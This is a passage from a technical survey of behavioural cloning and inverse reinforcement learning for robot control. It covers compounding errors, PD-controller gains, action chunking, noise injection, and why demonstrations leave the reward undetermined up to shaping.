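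This is probably not the whole explanation. In their simulations of linear systems at the edge of stability, the swings appeared only when the reward had a cliff, a point beyond which it drops suddenly. Walking has such a cliff if the expert's gait is close to overbalancing, because a clone that moves slightly differently then falls. The size of the swings also depends heavily on the task. They were much milder for Ant and Humanoid, even though Humanoid has many more state variables than Walker2d.

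### Why did longer runs not hurt on the same walker?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, also cloned an expert on Walker2d, which has a 17-dimensional state and a 6-dimensional action. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and the number of demonstrations up to 500. They measured *regret*, the expert's average reward minus the clone's, with rewards scaled so that the expert earns about 1 at every horizon. For a given number of demonstrations, regret stayed roughly the same as the horizon grew. It fell slightly in Beamrider, an Atari game with nine discrete actions.

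This doesn't contradict the exponential lower bounds, which are worst-case results. The walker may be an easier task, on which the clone and the body together damp small disturbances. A walking expert also passes through many postures, which may provide the coverage missing from the tasks constructed to prove those bounds. Foster and colleagues measured neither stability nor coverage, so both explanations are conjectures.

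If a clone loses a fixed amount of reward per step, its total loss grows in proportion to the horizon, but its normalised regret stays flat. Falls would still make normalised regret grow with the horizon. A clone with a 0.1% chance of falling at each step, and no reward after a fall, would lose about 2% of the expert's reward over 50 steps and 21% over 500. The flat curves are therefore evidence that the better clones rarely fell.

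Randomness in the policy is a third possible reason. The clones produced Gaussian action distributions whose mean and spread depended on the state, and the strongest lower bound for stable systems does not cover such policies. The log-loss theory that motivated the experiment doesn't strictly apply either, because the recorded expert was deterministic and always played the mean of its own distribution. Training with squared error instead of log-loss gave similar regret, so the choice of loss is unlikely to explain the result.

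The two walker studies conflict less than they seem to. Both found that cloning can match the expert on this task. Foster and colleagues used runs at most half as long as those of Block and colleagues, a different expert and a smaller network. They also reported one policy per training run, chosen by early stopping on validation loss, whereas Block and colleagues examined checkpoints throughout training.

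Foster and colleagues also compared validation loss with reward during one training run, with 500 demonstrations of 500 steps. The two were closely related with log-loss and less closely with squared error, where a cluster of policies had nearly the same validation loss but quite different rewards. An estimate of the Hellinger distance between whole trajectories tracked reward well with both losses.

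Regret rose with the horizon in two further tasks, a simple driving game and completing bracket sequences. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert becoming harder to represent as the task gets longer. They also write that instability probably occurs in practice, and that the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain it.

### The same prediction error under different controllers

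Many robot policies don't command the motors directly. They output a target position for each joint, and a *proportional-derivative (PD) controller* converts it into a torque:

$$\tau=K_p(a-q)-K_d\,\dot q+g(q).$$

Here $a$ is the target, $q$ the joint's position, $\dot q$ its velocity, and $g(q)$ a correction for gravity. The gain $K_p$ acts like the stiffness of a spring that pulls the joint towards the target, and $K_d$ acts like friction. A controller with low $K_p$ is *compliant*, and one with high $K_d$ relative to $K_p$ is *overdamped*, meaning the joint approaches its target slowly and without overshooting.

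In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) tested how these gains affect cloning. They recorded simulated demonstrations as torques, then calculated the targets that would reproduce the same motion under each pair of gains. Clones for different gains therefore trained on nearly identical states but learned to predict different actions. In all six manipulation tasks, with 100 runs per setting, clones for compliant and overdamped gains succeeded significantly more often than clones for other gains. They also had higher validation loss than clones for stiff gains.

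Bronars and colleagues replayed fixed sequences of targets to separate the controller's effect from the policy's, adding random errors about as large as the validation loss. Compliant, overdamped controllers still completed the task in most runs, but stiff ones failed completely. The compliant, overdamped setting again had the highest success rate on a real Franka arm, where they tested four settings with 100 new demonstrations each.

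Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, provides a theory for these results. Let $e$ be the difference between a joint's position and the expert's, and $\xi$ the clone's error in the target. For one joint with mass $m$,

$$m\,\ddot e=-K_p\,e-K_d\,\dot e+K_p\,\xi .$$

The prediction error enters multiplied by $K_p$, because a stiff joint follows a wrong target more forcefully. Damping then dissipates the resulting motion. If $\xi$ is pure noise of intensity $\sigma^2$, the variance of the position error settles at

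$$\frac{\sigma^2K_p}{2K_d}.$$

Doubling the stiffness doubles the variance, and doubling the damping halves it.

For a robot with $n$ joints, Seo counts a run as failed if the joint positions ever stray more than a distance $r$ from the expert's. With high probability over the training data,

$$P(\text{failure})\;\le\;2n(H+1)\exp\!\left(-\frac{r^2}{2n\,\Gamma\,(L_{\text{val}}+\varepsilon)}\right).$$

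$L_{\text{val}}$ is the validation loss, and $\varepsilon$ allows for the difference between that loss and the loss in execution. The *amplification* $\Gamma$ is the sum of the squared effects of errors in earlier targets on the current position. The bound depends on the product of amplification and loss, so a clone with twice the loss of another has the better bound if its controller's amplification is less than half as large.

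Seo checked this in a simulation of a single joint over 50 steps, with the same random target errors for every controller. Seo also tested trained clones on PickPlaceCan, a task in which a simulated arm moves a can, with three training runs per setting.

| Stiffness, damping | Single joint: failures | Can task: validation loss | Can task: amplification × loss | Can task: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
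| Low, high | 1% | 0.679 | 150,000 | 0% |
| High, high | 26% | 0.382 | 1,700,000 | 1.3% |
| Low, low | 22% | 0.714 | 2,400,000 | 21.3% |
| High, low | 75% | 0.270 | 140,000,000 | 89.3% |

On the can task, the setting with the lowest validation loss failed most often. The product of loss and amplification ranked all four settings correctly. To estimate the amplification, Seo disturbed a single action while the clone was running and measured how far the arm deviated afterwards. The loss in this product was measured on states near those the clone reached in execution, not on the demonstrations.

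Part of the reversal comes from units. The same target error produces four times as much torque at a stiffness of 200 as at 50, so the losses are not directly comparable. But units don't explain the effect of damping, which made the larger difference on the can task.

The formula is useful for ranking controllers but not for predicting failure rates. For the single joint with low stiffness and high damping, it gives a "probability" of about 2, whereas the simulated failure rate was 1%. It also assumes that errors at different steps are independent and average out to zero, so it omits the clone's own feedback, which causes exponential growth. Seo acknowledges that independence becomes less plausible as covariate shift accumulates. The formula can account for this shift only through $\varepsilon$, which cannot be determined from the demonstrations.

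The walker experiments show that two clones with almost the same validation loss can respond very differently to a deviation. The formula does not capture this difference when the gains are fixed, because $\Gamma$ is then the same for every clone. It therefore ranks the clone with the lowest loss first, which can be a mistake.

### What to measure besides validation loss

Validation loss is a reasonable way to detect a clone that has not learned the task, as long as the clones being compared use the same controller and action labels. It is a poor way to choose between clones that have all learned the task, or between controllers.

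Running the policy measures execution error directly, but a small number of runs leaves a lot of uncertainty. After 20 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, and after 100 it could be 3%. The runs also have to be as long as the real task. In the simulation of Simchowitz and colleagues, the clones would have looked better than random pushes in a short trial. If the policy comes from the middle of training, running the neighbouring checkpoints also helps, since large differences between them are a sign that the good result was luck.

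A push test, such as Seo's pulse measurement, reveals instability in fewer runs. It also includes the clone's reaction to the deviation, which an analysis of the controller alone leaves out.

If a model of the dynamics is available, local slopes can be checked without running the policy. Software can differentiate a neural-network policy at each recorded state to obtain $\hat K_t$. Multiplying the matrices $A_t+B_t\hat K_t$ along a demonstration then gives the growth of a small deviation over the whole path. Checking each matrix separately is not enough when the matrices change over time. The calculation is unreliable where a foot or gripper makes contact, because the derivatives can jump there.

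The direction of the push also matters. In System 1, the clone that has fully learned the response to $y$ but ignores $x$ appears stable after a push in $y$, because the push shrinks by a quarter at every step, but a push in $x$ grows by an eighth at every step.

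## Which changes to the policy or the data stop the growth of errors?

Errors grow when a clone responds wrongly to deviations that the demonstrations don't contain. A remedy can make the clone respond less to its own deviations, or it can add such deviations to the data. Each remedy also tests this explanation. For example, if the explanation is right, acting without feedback should help where the system damps deviations by itself and do harm where it doesn't.

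### Action chunking

With *action chunking*, a policy predicts several future actions at once and executes them in open loop before it observes the state again. Almost all leading robot policies now do this, although control engineers usually warn against acting without feedback.

Zhang and colleagues prove that chunking removes the dependence on the horizon if the system is incrementally stable in open loop. They measure the squared distance between the clone's and the expert's states and actions, summed over the run. Suppose each chunk has $\ell$ steps and

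$$\ell>\frac{\log c}{\log(1/\rho)},$$

where $c$ is a polynomial in the stability constant $C$ and the largest slope of the policy. Then

$$\text{trajectory error}\;\le\;\text{constant}\times\text{on-expert error},$$

with a constant that doesn't depend on $H$. (The on-expert error here is also squared, and it compares whole chunks.) The logarithm keeps the chunks fairly short. A tenfold increase in $c$ adds about 22 steps if $\rho=0.9$ and only about three if $\rho=0.5$.

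The theorem also requires each chunk to be the sequence of actions that some policy would take in some imagined system that the policy keeps stable. The imagined system does not have to resemble the real one.

In the earlier system $x_{t+1}=0.5x_t+u_t$, the expert uses $u=0.4x$ and the clone has a slope of 0.6. Suppose the clone's chunks instead fit the system $x_{t+1}=0.3x_t+u_t$, where its closed-loop slope would be 0.9. A chunk that starts at $x$ then applies the inputs $0.6x$, $0.54x$, $0.486x$ and so on. In the real system, a chunk of $\ell$ steps multiplies a deviation by $1.5\times0.9^{\ell}-0.5\times0.5^{\ell}$.

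| Steps per chunk | Factor per chunk | Deviation of size 1 after 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 45 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.11 |

The clone's slope has the same error in every row. With longer chunks, however, the original deviation fades by itself and the planned pushes fade too, so little deviation remains for the clone to respond to when it next observes the state.

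The lower bound for stable systems doesn't apply to such a policy, because its actions depend on an earlier state. The bound does apply to a clone that predicts eight actions but replans after executing one. Zhang and colleagues tested this difference on Tool Hang, a Robomimic benchmark task in which a simulated arm assembles a small stand and hangs a tool on it. They recorded 100 runs of a deterministic expert that sees the full state, and trained clones to predict chunks of various lengths. Executing slightly more actions per chunk raised the success rate sharply, while the number of actions predicted mattered much less.

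The arm in Tool Hang tracks position commands with a low-level controller, which makes the system stable in open loop. The simulated runner HalfCheetah has no such controller, and chunking failed badly there. The simplified pole model suggests why. If the first push of a 50-step chunk is off by 0.001, the tilt error grows by 10% per step and reaches about 0.1 radians before the clone next observes the pole.

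The contrast between these two tasks supports the theory but doesn't confirm every part of it. In particular, ordinary training doesn't force a network's chunks to correspond to a stable imagined system. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest using regularisation to enforce the correspondence.

### Delayed policies

Chunking commits the robot to a sequence of actions and bases most of them on an old observation. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) separated these two changes with a *delayed policy*, which makes a new prediction at every step, but from an observation several steps old. A network trained to predict chunks can run this way without retraining.

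The experiments mainly used diffusion policies, which generate actions by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. The tasks came from Robomimic and from Libero, a benchmark of simulated household manipulation with 50 human demonstrations per task. In the table, "random delay" means the policy draws a new delay at every step, and "ensemble" means several chunking networks trained from different starting weights.

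| Success rate (%) | Single step | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 94.1 |
| Libero-10 (10 tasks) | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 | 90.6 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 | 88.3 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 41.5 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 | 87.6 |

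On the 90 Libero tasks, a fixed delay did better than chunking, so the policy did not need to commit to a sequence of actions there. On Tool Hang, the delay recovered only half of the gain from chunking.

Part of the benefit of chunking comes from the way people act. In the Libero-90 data, the observation from ten steps (half a second) earlier predicted the recorded action better than the current one did. People pause, for example when they reach a drawer handle, and a policy that sees only the current state can't tell how long the pause has lasted. But across the 90 tasks, how much better old observations predicted the expert had little correlation with how much chunking improved the success rate. In several tasks the single-step policy predicted the expert about equally well and still failed far more often, as one would expect if its errors compounded.

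Lazzati and colleagues give bounds for this effect in deterministic systems where the next state changes by at most 1 per unit change in state or action, and for policies whose actions change by at most 1 per unit change in state. If the clone is off course by $d$, that deviation can carry over in full to the next state, and the resulting change in the clone's action can add another $d$, so the deviation can double at every step. They construct a task in which a single-step clone with on-expert error $\epsilon$ loses reward of at least order $2^H\epsilon$.

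In a chunk of $k$ steps, all $k$ actions respond to the same observation, so each adds at most $d$ and the deviation grows from $d$ to at most $(k+1)d$. Over the whole run, the loss is at most of order

$$(k+1)^{H/k}\,\epsilon .$$

A policy with a delay of $k$ steps has the same bound, because its next $k$ actions also respond to states from before the latest errors. For $H=100$, the factor falls from about $10^{30}$ for single steps to $2.6\times10^{10}$ for $k=10$ and 2,601 for $k=50$. These figures assume the same $\epsilon$ in each case, although actions further ahead are usually harder to predict.

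These factors are still far too large to explain success rates of 90%. Lazzati and colleagues note that if the action is a target position that the robot reaches almost immediately, the loss is of order $H^2\epsilon$ for single steps and at most $H^2\epsilon/k$ for chunks or delays. Many robot arms probably behave more like this.

They argue that *implicit ensembling* explains the part of chunking's benefit that a fixed delay does not. A chunking network learns to predict each action from the current observation, from the previous one, and so on. It therefore contains several predictors of the same action, and switching between them can make the policy more robust. The random-delay results support this explanation, as do tests on a real Franka arm. In three tasks on the arm, with 50 runs per method, random delays matched or beat chunking, but a fixed delay generally did not.

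Averaging the predictions from different delays gave a lower validation error than chunking, but on Tool Hang it succeeded in 42.2% of runs, compared with 71.8% for random switching. This fits the idea of an ensemble less well, since ensembles usually help because averaging reduces error. Random switching may have some other benefit. The delayed policies did worse than chunking at 50 to 60 actions per second, where successive human actions are more strongly correlated.

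Both papers find that chunking reduces compounding errors, even when the expert reacts only to the current state, and that learning better features from longer predictions is not the main benefit. They disagree about how much compounding errors contribute to the gains seen with human demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues prove that long chunks are sufficient in a stable system, but not that they are necessary. A delay can also stabilise the earlier example. A clone that reacts to the state from two steps before pushes with $0.486x_{t-2}$, and deviations die out because $0.5+0.486$ is below 1.

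### Longer memory and expert corrections

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that chunking mostly compensates for missing memory. Their diffusion policies received only the last two camera frames and always predicted 15 actions, and the robot executed between one and 15 of them before replanning.

With human demonstrations, executing an intermediate number of actions before replanning worked best in all four simulated tasks. With an automated expert that reacted only to information available to the clone, replanning after nearly every action worked best. Adding pauses, hidden plans and repeated alignment movements to a scripted expert made intermediate lengths best again. Clones that replanned often would hover over a table leg or align it repeatedly without ever inserting it. A long enough chunk carries the robot past the point where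 it would start another cycle.

Zeng and colleagues also tested for compounding errors directly on the table-leg task with HG-DAgger, a method in which a person decides when the expert should take over from the clone. In each of three rounds, they collected 50 failed runs for each of five execution lengths, and an annotator marked when each run began to go wrong. A scripted expert then completed the task from that point, and they added 40 of these corrections to the training data. If short execution lengths fail because errors compound, corrections should help them most.

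The corrections fixed missed insertions and similar slips, but they shortened the best execution length only slightly for the memoryless expert and not noticeably for the expert with pauses. That expert's corrections contained the same ambiguous pauses as the original data.

This is good evidence that memory matters more than compounding errors on this task, but it doesn't measure how fast deviations grow. The result also depends on the amount of data. With 100 demonstrations, even the clone of the memoryless expert did best when it executed four actions at a time, but this advantage disappeared with 200. In the gear-insertion task, Zeng and colleagues added noise to the automated expert so that the clone wouldn't easily leave the region covered by the data. Because adding noise is itself a remedy for compounding errors, that task is weaker evidence of how well single-step clones do without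 one.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that scarce data may also explain why chunking helped on Tool Hang with a deterministic, memoryless expert. Their other possible explanation is that the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, and keeping only its successful runs can make the recorded actions depend on more than the current state.

Their own remedy is to give the policy a longer memory. With 16 to 20 frames of history, the best policies on the table-leg task replanned after one or two actions. Trained on 1,000 demonstrations from the scripted expert with pauses, the best long-memory policy succeeded in 93.2% of runs and the best two-frame policy in 90.6%.

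On real robots, policies that used eight frames and replanned every two actions succeeded in 90% of runs at dispensing a single pill, compared with 75% for policies that used two frames and eight-action chunks. At sliding paper into a bag, the rates were 85% and 80%. With 20 runs per setting, these differences could be due to chance. Twelve frames did worse than eight when replanning every two actions, which suggests that longer histories need more data. Lazzati and colleagues report that policies conditioned on the full history typically perform very poorly.

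### Random, abrupt and history-dependent policies

The lower bound for stable systems covers smooth policies that have no memory and whose randomness is the same in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues show that dropping any one of these restrictions is enough to escape the bound on their construction. They illustrate the idea with a system that has one unknown sign:

$$x_{t+1}=\xi\rho\,x_t+u_t,\qquad \xi=+1\text{ or }-1 .$$

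Suppose the learner knows $\rho>1$ but not $\xi$, and an earlier mistake has left the state at a small value $\epsilon$. Close to zero, a smooth deterministic policy is nearly a straight line with slope $k$, so the closed-loop slope is $k+\rho$ for one sign of $\xi$ and $k-\rho$ for the other. These slopes differ by $2\rho>2$, so they cannot both lie between −1 and 1, as in the pair of linear systems.

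Other kinds of policy can cope. Suppose that $\rho=1.5$ and $\epsilon=0.001$.

- A policy with memory can do nothing for one step. The state moves to 0.0015 or −0.0015, which reveals the sign, and the next action returns it to zero.
- A random policy can choose between $u=1.5x$ and $u=-1.5x$ by tossing a coin at each step. Half the time the state goes to zero, and otherwise it triples. It exceeds 1 only after seven wrong guesses in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 128.
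- An abrupt policy can choose according to the size of $x$. Divide the possible sizes into bands, each reaching three times as far as the one before, and let neighbouring bands use opposite guesses. A wrong guess triples the state and moves it into the next band, where the guess is right.

The coin-tossing policy avoids most failures, but its average deviation still grows by half at every step until the cap on costs limits it. This is consistent with the weaker lower bound for policies with state-dependent randomness.

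All three strategies require that the policy have only one thing to find out. In the lower bound for unstable systems, the dynamics rotate deviations differently at every step, so no policy can stop the errors from growing by guessing or by remembering earlier steps. It is also unclear whether trained networks find such strategies. In the simulations of Simchowitz and colleagues, diffusion policies strayed less than squared-error clones, and less still with chunking, but all of them eventually did worse than random pushes.

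### Binned actions with log-loss

A policy that chooses among action bins is also outside the class of smooth policies. For a stochastic expert, Cao and Xie's $H^2\varepsilon_q$ bound on the effect of rounding depends on stable dynamics and a smoothness condition called *total-variation continuity*. Under this condition, the total-variation distance between a policy's action distributions in two states is at most proportional to the distance between the states.

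This continuity stops the feedback. We can pair the random choices of an ideal run and a run with rounded actions so that they agree as often as possible. While both runs choose the same bins, they differ only by rounding, and stability keeps the gap between their states at order $\varepsilon_q$. The chance that they choose different bins at a given step is then also of order $\varepsilon_q$. Over $H$ steps, the chance of at least one disagreement is of order $H\varepsilon_q$, and each disagreement can cause errors in up to $H$ steps.

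Gaussian policies satisfy this condition, but deterministic ones generally don't, because a tiny change of state near the edge of a bin changes the action. For deterministic experts, Cao and Xie therefore ignore action differences of up to a few bin widths, which removes the $H^2$ term if the expert's slope is small enough. In the system $x_{t+1}=0.5x_t+u_t$, a constant change in the action eventually changes the state by twice as much, so the slope must be below one half. The expert $u=0.4x$ meets this bound, but feedback with so small a slope cannot destabilise the system in the first place.

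Learned bins can violate this condition, so they can lose a constant fraction of the reward even in a stable task. With Gaussian noise in the dynamics, the guaranteed loss falls to a fraction of order $1/|\log\varepsilon_q|$, which shrinks only very slowly as the bins improve.

Cao and Xie also propose a method that doesn't need continuity. The learner fits a model of the dynamics along with the policy, simulates a whole run from the initial state, and executes the resulting actions without looking at the real states. In effect, it uses a single chunk as long as the task. The bound on the loss becomes

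$$H\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|+\log|\mathcal M|}{N}}+\varepsilon_q\right),$$

where $\mathcal M$ is the set of candidate models. The rounding term now grows only in proportion to $H$, which matches the lower bound. In return, the learner needs an accurate model of the dynamics, and the system must be stable enough to run without feedback.

### Putting recoveries into the data

If the system is unstable in open loop, changing only the policy or the training method can't rule out exponential error growth. The data have to show how the expert recovers.

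In DAgger, the classic method, the learner runs its current policy, asks the expert what to do in the states it reached, adds the answers to the dataset, retrains and repeats. DART, which Laskey and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead adds noise modelled on the learner's errors to the expert's actions, so that the expert demonstrates how to recover. Both methods normally need several rounds of data collection.

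Zhang and colleagues show that one round with plain noise is enough under certain conditions. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Record part of the demonstrations normally.
2. In the rest, execute the expert's action plus random noise, $\pi_E(x)+\sigma z$, where $z$ is drawn evenly from a ball of radius 1.
3. In these runs, record the action $\pi_E(x)$ that the expert intended, without the noise.
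4. Train an ordinary clone on all the data together.

Noise works because a clone's errors affect the system through its actions, and the added noise enters in the same place. In the linear approximation near the expert's path, the covariance of the deviations at step $t$ is about $\sigma^2W_t$, up to a constant that depends on the type of noise, with

$$W_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\Phi_{t,s}B_sB_s^{\top}\Phi_{t,s}^{\top}.$$

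$B_s$ describes how an action changes the next state, and $\Phi_{t,s}$ describes how the expert's closed-loop system carries that change forward to step $t$. $W_t$ is large in directions where the system magnifies small action errors, so the noisy demonstrations vary most in those directions. The demonstrations provide little data in directions that actions hardly affect, but a clone's errors hardly affect those directions either.

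For the gentle expert in the pole model, $W_t$ approaches $1+0.81+0.81^2+\dots\approx5.3$, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in the pushes spreads the tilt by about 0.046 radians. This is enough to keep a clone with an on-expert error of 0.001 stable, but a standard deviation of 0.002 would not be. In the pair of linear systems with identical demonstrations, once any noise moves $x$ away from zero, the data immediately show which system the learner is in.

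The guarantee applies if the expert keeps the system incrementally stable and if the expert, the dynamics and the clone are all smooth. With half of the demonstrations clean and $\sigma$ below a limit set by the smoothness,

$$\text{trajectory error}\;\le\;\text{constant}\times\frac{H}{\sigma^2}\times\text{error on the mixed data}.$$

Both errors are squared, as in the chunking theorem, but here the system may be unstable in open loop. If large prediction errors are rare enough, the horizon $H$ affects only a correction term, which is of order $H/\sigma^4$ times the square of the error on the mixed data. For $H=100$, $\sigma=0.5$ and an error of 0.0001, this term is about 0.00002, ignoring constants.

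The clean demonstrations are necessary because noise in a curved system also shifts the average path. Zhang and colleagues construct two experts that are hard to distinguish from noisy runs alone, although a single clean run would tell them apart. A learner with only noisy runs is therefore likely to have a trajectory error of at least order $\sigma^4$. To reduce this error, it would have to keep the noise very small, but then the data would determine the slopes poorly. If the data also include clean runs, the noise can be much larger.

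Tests in the MuJoCo physics simulator agree with these predictions. On HalfCheetah, adding fairly large noise improved the clone about as much as DAgger and DART did, and it didn't require running the clone during data collection. On Humanoid, adding noise was more reliable than either, because DAgger sometimes learned from poor runs of the clone and DART could shape its noise too aggressively.

Noise of about 0.4 per motor, on a scale from −1 to 1, improved the HalfCheetah clone when the recorded actions left out the noise, but made the clone far worse when they included it. The share of runs without noise mattered little once there were enough noisy ones.

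These tests used trained neural networks as experts. Zeng and colleagues used a scripted expert that pauses and follows hidden plans, and found that moderate noise improved success at some execution lengths, while badly chosen settings reduced it. Noise also causes a problem for chunking, because the later actions in a recorded chunk respond to disturbances that the clone couldn't have predicted. On a real robot, random movements may be unsafe or spoil a delicate task, and Zhang and colleagues note that noise of equal size in every direction may be unsuitable for very dexterous work.

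### Experts whose data are already well spread

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary cloning avoids exponential error growth when the expert varies enough without added noise, even if the system is unstable in open loop. Their result assumes that the expert's state has a probability density at every time step after the first. It also assumes that, inside some convex region, the logarithm of this density changes at a limited rate, and that the state lies outside the region or close to its edge only with a small probability $\eta$.

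The expert must also keep the system incrementally stable, and both policies must be deterministic, smooth and bounded. Once the on-expert error is small enough,

$$\text{execution error}\;\le\;c\,H\,d^2\,\frac{C^2}{(1-\rho)^2}\,\big(\text{on-expert error}+\sqrt{\eta}\,\big),$$

where $d$ is the number of state variables and $c$ depends on the size and curvature of the policies. The bound holds because widely spread states limit the clone's slope error.

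The bound grows only in proportion to $H$, but its constants are large. With $d=4$, $H=100$, $C=1$, $\rho=0.9$ and limits of 1 on the size and curvature of the actions, the factor in front of the bracket is 6.4 million. Since the execution error can't exceed 100, the bound is informative only for on-expert errors below about 0.000016. It shows that spread-out data prevent exponential growth, but engineers can't use it to work out how many demonstrations they need.

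The density condition is also strict. It fails if a skilled expert returns to the same narrow path every time, or if the expert's states never vary in some direction. Noise injection requires variation only in the directions that actions can strongly affect, which is a weaker condition.

### Conditions and costs

| Remedy | Main conditions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Action chunking | Stability in open loop; long enough chunks | Slower reaction to surprises |
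| Delayed policies | Old observations predict the expert's actions well | Slower reaction; a delay to tune |
| Longer memory | The history reveals what the expert is responding to | More data |
| Random or abrupt policies | Little uncertainty about the dynamics | Occasional large failures; no general guarantee |
| Binned actions with log-loss | Stability in open loop; similar action choices in similar states | Rounding error that more data can't remove |
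| DAgger | An expert who can label the clone's states | Repeated runs with a flawed clone |
| Noise injection | A stable expert; smooth dynamics; some clean runs | Disturbed and possibly unsafe demonstrations |
| Well-spread demonstrations | A stable expert; variation in every direction | Less consistent demonstrations |

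## Why do demonstrations not determine the reward?

The error in behavioural cloning comes from estimating the expert's policy, so better data can reduce it. Inverse reinforcement learning has a further problem that no amount of data from one expert in one environment can solve. Many different rewards lead to the same behaviour, so even the expert's exact policy would not determine the expert's reward.

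### Trivial rewards and reward shaping

If the reward is constant, such as zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, including the expert's. A constant reward is therefore always a solution to the inverse problem. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and, to address it, looked for the reward with the largest margin.

Excluding constant rewards still does not determine the reward. A reward of 1 for doing what the expert would do, and 0 for anything else, also makes the expert optimal but does not reveal what the expert wants. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) shows that, when states and actions are continuous, the sum of any two rewards compatible with the expert being optimal is also compatible, as is any positive multiple of one.

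A less obvious ambiguity comes from *reward shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) analysed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Take any bounded function $g$ of the state, and add $g(s_t)-\gamma g(s_{t+1})$ to the reward at each step. Over a whole run the additions cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\big[g(s_t)-\gamma g(s_{t+1})\big]=g(s_0).$$

The total added reward depends only on the starting state, which the agent cannot influence, so the optimal policy stays the same. Engineers use shaping to speed up learning, for example by giving a robot credit for approaching its goal and taking the credit back if it retreats. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, shaping and multiplying the reward by a positive number are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

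### All rewards that fit a soft-optimal expert

The soft-optimal model removes part of the ambiguity. An expert with a zero reward would choose all actions equally often, so the learner can rule out a zero reward if the expert prefers some actions to others. If the learner knows the temperature $\lambda$, it can also determine the scale of the reward, because an expert with twice the reward would act less randomly. It still cannot distinguish between rewards that differ only by shaping.

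Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for every reward that fits. For any function $f$ of the state, let

$$R_f(s,a)=f(s)+\lambda\log\pi_E(a\mid s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(s')\mid s,a\big].$$

This is the earlier formula for the reward, with an arbitrary $f$ in place of the unknown value function $V$. To check that $R_f$ leads to the expert's policy, suppose that its value function is $f$. Then

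$$Q(s,a)=R_f(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s')\mid s,a]=f(s)+\lambda\log\pi_E(a\mid s),$$

$$\lambda\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}=f(s)+\lambda\log\sum_a\pi_E(a\mid s)=f(s).$$

The second line shows that $f$ satisfies the equation for the soft value. That equation has only one bounded solution, so $f$ is the value function of $R_f$. The soft-optimal policy is $e^{(Q-f)/\lambda}$, which equals $\pi_E$ by the first line. Conversely, every compatible reward has this form, with its own value function as $f$. Any two compatible rewards therefore differ only by shaping.

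With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, leaving $n$ degrees of freedom in the reward. Cao and colleagues illustrated this with a random task that had 10 states, 5 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They gave the learner the exact policy and transition probabilities, so there was no estimation error, and fitted a reward from each of six random starting points. The fitted rewards reproduced the expert's action probabilities to within about 0.0001 but did not match the true reward.

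In a continuous space, $f$ is a function instead of a list of $n$ numbers. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) proves that $f$ can be any function whose mean square over the expert's states is finite, so the set of compatible rewards is infinite-dimensional. Assuming smoothness makes estimation possible in continuous spaces, but it does not single out one reward, because shaping a smooth reward with a smooth function gives another smooth reward.

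The ambiguity is no larger a share of the problem in a continuous task than in a finite one. For a cart that can only be pushed left or right, the reward consists of two functions of the state, one for each action. The expert's policy determines their difference once $f$ is chosen, but $f$ can be any function of the state. Half of the numbers are also free in a finite task with two actions. However, ten additional facts could determine the reward in such a task with ten states, whereas no finite list of facts about individual states can determine it in a continuous task.

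### Three rewards for the same pole

In the simplified pole model, the tilt follows $x_{t+1}=1.1x_t+u_t$. Suppose the expert's true reward is $-x^2$, which penalises tilt but not pushes. The soft-optimal expert draws its push from a normal distribution with mean $-1.1x$ and variance $\lambda/(2\gamma)$. On average, the push cancels the whole tilt in one step.

Up to a constant, $\lambda\log\pi_E(u\mid x)$ equals $-\gamma(1.1x+u)^2$, where $\pi_E$ is now a probability density. The next state is $1.1x+u$, so the compatible rewards are

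$$R_f(x,u)=f(x)-\gamma(1.1x+u)^2-\gamma f(1.1x+u).$$

Three choices of $f$ give three very different rewards:

| $f(x)$ | Reward, up to a constant | Average push in the original system | Average push if the motor is twice as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-x^2$ | $-x^2$ (avoid tilt) | $-1.1x$ | $-0.55x$ |
| $0$ | $-\gamma(1.1x+u)^2$ (copy the expert's push) | $-1.1x$ | $-1.1x$ |
| $x^2$ | $x^2-2\gamma(1.1x+u)^2$ (seek tilt, but pay for causing it) | $-1.1x$ | As hard as possible |

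In the original system, nobody could tell the three rewards apart by watching the agent. If the motor is replaced with one twice as strong, the system becomes $x_{t+1}=1.1x_t+2u_t$. An agent with the tilt-avoiding reward halves its pushes and still brings the pole upright. An agent with the copying reward pushes as before, which turns a tilt of $x$ into $1.1x-2.2x=-1.1x$. The pole swings from side to side, and each swing is 10% larger than the last. Even without noise, a tilt of 0.01 radians reaches about 1.17 radians after 50 steps.

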